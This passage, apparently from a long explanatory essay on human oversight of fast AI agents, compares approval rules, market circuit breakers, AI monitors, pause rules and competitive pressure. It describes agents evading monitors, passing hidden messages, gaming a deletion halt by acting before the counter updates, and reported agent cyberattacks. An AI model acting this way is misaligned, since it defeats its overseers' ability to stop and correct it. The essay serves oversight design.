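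Pledges about nuclear weapons are more specific. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Biden's administration also prohibited AI uses that would remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier memorandum and its guidance, including that prohibition. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although its classified annex may. Under a defence law from December 2024, it is still US policy that AI shouldn't undermine the need for human action in carrying out a nuclear order.

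A pledge to keep people in control solves only part of the problem, even if every government honors it. If AI interprets the radar data, estimates the chance of an attack and recommends a reply, a president with a few minutes to decide may do little more than approve the recommendation. Governments also can't inspect each other's software to check whether the pledge is being kept.

### Approving every action or only a few

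Requiring approval lets a person decide before the system acts, but they still have to understand the request and notice anything wrong with it. The more requests they get, the less time they have for each one.

Anthropic's automatic check on its internal agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Participants in Yan's experiment took eight seconds per action. At that rate, the company would have needed over 13,000 full-time reviewers to make the same decisions, and approval fatigue would presumably have made many of them worthless. If people reviewed only irreversible actions, and one action in 100,000 were irreversible, they would have about 10,000 to review, and ten full-time reviewers could spend ten minutes on each.

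Requiring approval for fewer actions also slows an agent much less. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions at five seconds each would work for about 83 minutes.

| Approval rule | Time spent waiting | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 83 minutes |
| Every action, one minute each | 1,000 minutes | 18 hours |
| Three irreversible actions, ten minutes each | 30 minutes | 113 minutes |

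Requiring approval for every action makes the job take 13 times as long, so somebody will eventually turn the approval requests off. Requiring it for only three actions makes the job take about a third longer, even though each reviewer gets ten times as long to think.

There is some evidence that people do better with fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests, though not necessarily for safety reasons. No experiment has shown that reviewers reliably catch a dangerous irreversible action when they see only a few requests a month.

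Some official rules already require human oversight of AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. The US Department of Homeland Security now requires human oversight for "high-impact" uses of AI and forbids staff to rely only on AI outputs for arrests. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* adds that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the policy, including its prohibitions, as long as the exception is lawful and documented.

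Selective approval also depends on sorting the actions correctly. Copying a customer list into another folder looks reversible, but it isn't if the folder is public. An agent could also reach an irreversible result through a hundred steps that each look harmless. The sorting therefore has to account for what an action makes possible, which requires a company to know its own systems well.

### Halts that don't wait for a decision

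An automatic halt stops a system without waiting for a person to decide or act, and gives people time to understand what is happening. The five-second pause of 2010 covered only futures, so American regulators and exchanges later added price bands for individual shares. During most of the day, shares in most large companies may not trade at prices more than 5% above or below their average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

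On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall in share prices at the opening set off 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Each pause was reasonable by itself, but together they made the market harder to understand. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't price a fund when shares it held weren't trading. The exchanges later changed how paused securities reopen.

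A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall halts trading again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. When the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States, the 7% limit halted trading four times in eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt in New York | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
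| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The market never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed trading. The exchanges were judging a rule they had designed, and nobody could know how the month would have gone without it. Each halt gave people 15 minutes to think, but on three of the four days prices ended lower than they were when trading stopped, with the news about the pandemic still bad.

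China's version of the circuit breaker lasted four days, from 4 to 7 January 2016. A 5% fall in a main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. After the halt, trading lasted only a minute or two before the 7% limit closed the market. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

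The narrow gap between the limits was probably part of the problem. Once Chinese shares had fallen 5%, a further drop of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry. Economists call this rush towards a limit the magnet effect. The American limits are six and seven points apart, and the first two only pause trading. The American working group found little sign of the effect in March 2020, so it seems to depend on the design of the limits and the circumstances.

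An AI agent that can plan might respond similarly. If it expects to be halted after deleting 1,000 files, it has a reason to delete the most important 999 first, or to finish before the counter updates.

A halt works only if a computer can measure its trigger and stopping leaves things reasonably safe. *Regulating AI Agents* explains why both conditions are difficult to meet for agents. Engineers have to specify the trigger in advance, but agents work in new situations. Some actions also leave no safe state to return to.

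| AI activity | Can a computer measure a trigger? | Is it safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Yes, for example forbidden internet traffic | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Trading | Yes, losses or positions | Mostly, but open positions can still lose money |
| Changing company software | Partly, by counting deletions or machines reached | Usually, if staff can undo half-finished changes |
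| Driving a car or running a power grid | Yes | Only with a safe fallback |
| Persuading people | Poorly | Yes, but people may already have acted |
| Spreading between other people's computers | Partly | No one can stop every copy |

Training runs and tests are therefore unusually well suited to automatic halts, and they were also where OpenAI's agents went wrong in 2026. Automatic halts are harder to use in driving because a car that switches off on a motorway creates a new emergency.

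Someone must also have the power to halt every system involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three cases. If one organisation controls all the agents, it can stop them all. If several organisations share agreed rules, much as in a stock market, a common halt works if the members have accepted it beforehand. If agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge, a company can stop its own agents, but the others carry on.

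### AI systems that watch other AI systems

An AI monitor can read as fast as an agent writes, so it is the only supervisor that can examine every action of a large group of agents. This shortens the time needed to notice a problem. If the monitor can also block actions, it decides and acts without waiting for a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automatic check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did.

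The obvious weakness is that the monitor may have the same faults as the agent. If two models learned from similar text and similar training, a command that looks harmless to one may look harmless to the other. Suppose each of two monitors misses 11% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 1.2%

of them. But if 8% of dangerous actions exploit a blind spot they share, both miss at least 8%, and the second monitor has added very little. Models from different companies, or simple fixed rules alongside a model, should make their mistakes less alike.

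Agents may also learn to avoid the monitor. Reid and colleagues list hidden messages between agents as one of the dangers, and warn that some oversight techniques rely on features of current models that may not last. For example, reading an agent's reasoning works only while the agent writes down the reasoning that matters. A company that trains agents against its monitor could end up with agents that are good at looking harmless.

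Stricter monitors stop more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's check blocked about one action in 47,000. If it blocked one in 1,000, a billion actions a month would produce a million blocks, most of them probably mistakes. The company could make blocked agents find another way, but this slows the work and gives them practice at getting around obstacles. It could also let people review the blocked actions, but they would soon get used to approving them. A monitor that passes too many doubtful cases to people can cause a problem that Reid and colleagues mention, in which oversight reaches its limit before people can intervene.

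### Deciding before the emergency

People can do some of their deciding in advance, when they have weeks to think. A rule for pausing a system is a good example. If a pause costs *C* and the harm it would prevent costs *H*, pausing is worthwhile on average when the probability of harm is greater than

*C* / *H*

Suppose stopping a training run for a day costs $1 million and a serious incident would cost $500 million. The company should stop the run whenever the chance of an incident is above 0.2%, or one in 500. At that threshold, 499 out of 500 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who orders ten such pauses in a row will look foolish even if every decision was right, so it helps if the company has agreed on the rule beforehand. The rule is hard to apply because nobody can precisely calculate the probability of a new kind of failure.

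Letting people lower down stop the work without first convincing a committee shortens the decision further. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each station is asked in turn before a rocket launch, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. The factory example fits an AI company better than the rocket example because agents are already running when the problem appears.

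Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each organisation to show a stop mechanism that it has used or tested under independent observation, or to admit that it has neither. This is sensible, because a rehearsal may reveal that the person on call lacks a password, or that switching off one agent leaves its helpers running. Practice can also help people respond. Drivers who had already taken back control once did it faster the next time, and the officers at NORAD in 1979 had a practised way of checking the alarm. But people can only rehearse emergencies they have imagined, and a test they expect on a weekday morning won't show how they would respond to an unexpected emergency at the weekend.

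A delay on irreversible actions works differently, because it lengthens the response window. With a delay *D*, people can stop the harm if

response time < response window + *D*

In the invented company described earlier, the fast agent needed 4.8 hours to copy the customer records and make them public. The company needed 11 hours to respond, even with an immediate alarm. A 12-hour hold on large transfers to outside servers would give the company 16.8 hours, so it could stop the leak with almost six hours to spare.

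Banks use similar holds. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But a delay is useless if nobody uses it to check for problems. Knight Capital's staff received warning emails for 89 minutes and didn't read them. A hold also won't help if waiting is harmful, as it would be for an urgent medical order.

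*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such decisions into the law. Each agent would be registered to an identifiable person or company, and software would check the agent's authority and the applicable law each time it acts. Authorities could also revoke an agent's permission to act. The system could block a forbidden payment immediately, but it has had little testing. Unregistered agents could ignore it, and legal terms such as "reasonable" are hard to express in software.

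AI can also help people understand an emergency sooner, for example by sorting logs and listing options. Hugging Face lost time when commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so a company should find out beforehand which model will help. If a model is itself under investigation, the company should avoid relying only on models from the same family. If people have prepared a few standard responses, an assistant can present those instead of a new plan that someone would have to check.

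### Slowing development

The measures described so far deal with a particular system or event. Slower development would give people more time to put them in place, though it wouldn't add to the minutes people have to respond once an existing agent has gone wrong. If the time horizon of leading models doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow fourfold in 16 months instead of sixteenfold.

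Calls for this in 2026 included a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In the essay, Amodei argued that the industry must slow the improvement of its most advanced systems. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

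So far, the companies have promised more scrutiny but not a slower pace. An evaluator with an employee's access may notice a problem sooner than a regulator would. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn slowed some work, but they were responses to incidents and doubts about safeguards, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

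Courts may add pressure. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety. A judgment against the company could make careless speed more expensive for everyone. The court hasn't yet ruled on the allegations, and a judgment could take years.

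Amodei recognised the main limit. He thought that pacing among democracies depends on keeping a lead over China, and that stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond by citing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, but a training run is software on chips that also do ordinary work, so an AI treaty would need new ways to check what the chips are doing.

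### If a rival drops the human step

The same objection applies to every one of these measures that takes time. If one side waits for a person and the other doesn't, the side that waits will lose. It may then drop the human step too, or be replaced by someone who already has. This can happen with armies as well as with companies competing for customers, even if every side would prefer that they all wait.

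An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can bring the time a military needs to observe and interpret close to zero, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. The article starts with computer networks, where the pressure for speed is strongest. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, which shows that the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first known attack on it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. At that pace, a defender who waits for a committee to approve each repair risks being attacked before the repair is made.

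The article also argues that there is little point in using a machine if the person in the loop redoes its work, and that there may be little point in having the person otherwise. This is too simple, because checking often takes much less work than doing, and a reviewer can look for one dangerous feature without repeating the analysis. But it is a fair criticism of reviewers who approve a list of targets without time to examine any of them.

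US policy shows signs of this pressure. The White House justified faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that agencies must now end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports that the government had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company kept its limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A supplier that insists on human involvement can therefore lose business to a less restrictive competitor.

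Removing the step may also be easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the United States classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A new order could take that role away from their operators without any new engineering.

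Rivals have kept slower, safer designs even when nuclear war was at stake. From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers could take off on a warning, but they had to turn back at a set point unless the crew received a coded order to continue. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the final decision to officers in a bunker.

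Both governments had a strong reason to keep a person involved, since a mistaken launch would have destroyed their own country too. They also had forces that could survive a first attack, so a delay of a few minutes didn't mean defeat. A company whose agents delete someone else's data has less to fear, so the nuclear cases are weaker evidence about whether companies will keep a person involved.

Stock exchanges offer mixed evidence on whether slower systems can compete with faster ones. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to protect slower traders. It has survived among faster rivals, but with only a few percent of trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Neither delay gave a person time to decide anything, but they show that a slower design can attract some customers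 without becoming the standard.

Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older mechanisms of control, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That counts against the idea that nobody can go first. However, the list consists of mechanisms that people remember, so it is unlikely to include rules that were abandoned early because of competition.

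The objection is much weaker once reversible actions are separated from irreversible ones. The American bomber crews took off quickly, because they could turn back, but waited for an order before doing anything they couldn't undo.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Does waiting lose the contest? | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an infected computer | Yes | Often | Automatic, with review afterwards |
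| Installing a security repair | Usually | Increasingly | Automatic, with a way back |
| Attacking another country's network | Often not | Seldom | Approval by a person |
| Launching nuclear weapons | No | Not if the forces survive a first attack | Approval by a person |
| Shooting down an incoming missile | No | Yes | Automatic within limits set beforehand |

The Cipher Brief's argument is strong in the first two rows, where a defender can match a fast attacker without letting a machine do anything irreversible. In the next two, the human step usually does little harm compared with a mistake. A rival who drops it may gain an advantage, but also takes on the risk that its own machines will start a war or attack the wrong target.

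The case in the last row remains difficult because the action is irreversible and there may be no time to ask anyone. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in this position, and the limits on their system were too loose for airspace with so many friendly aircraft. Commanders can restrict such a weapon to a particular area, period and type of target, and switch off its automatic mode when the threat it was designed for is absent. Switching off that mode gives a rival no advantage unless the rival has a missile in the air.
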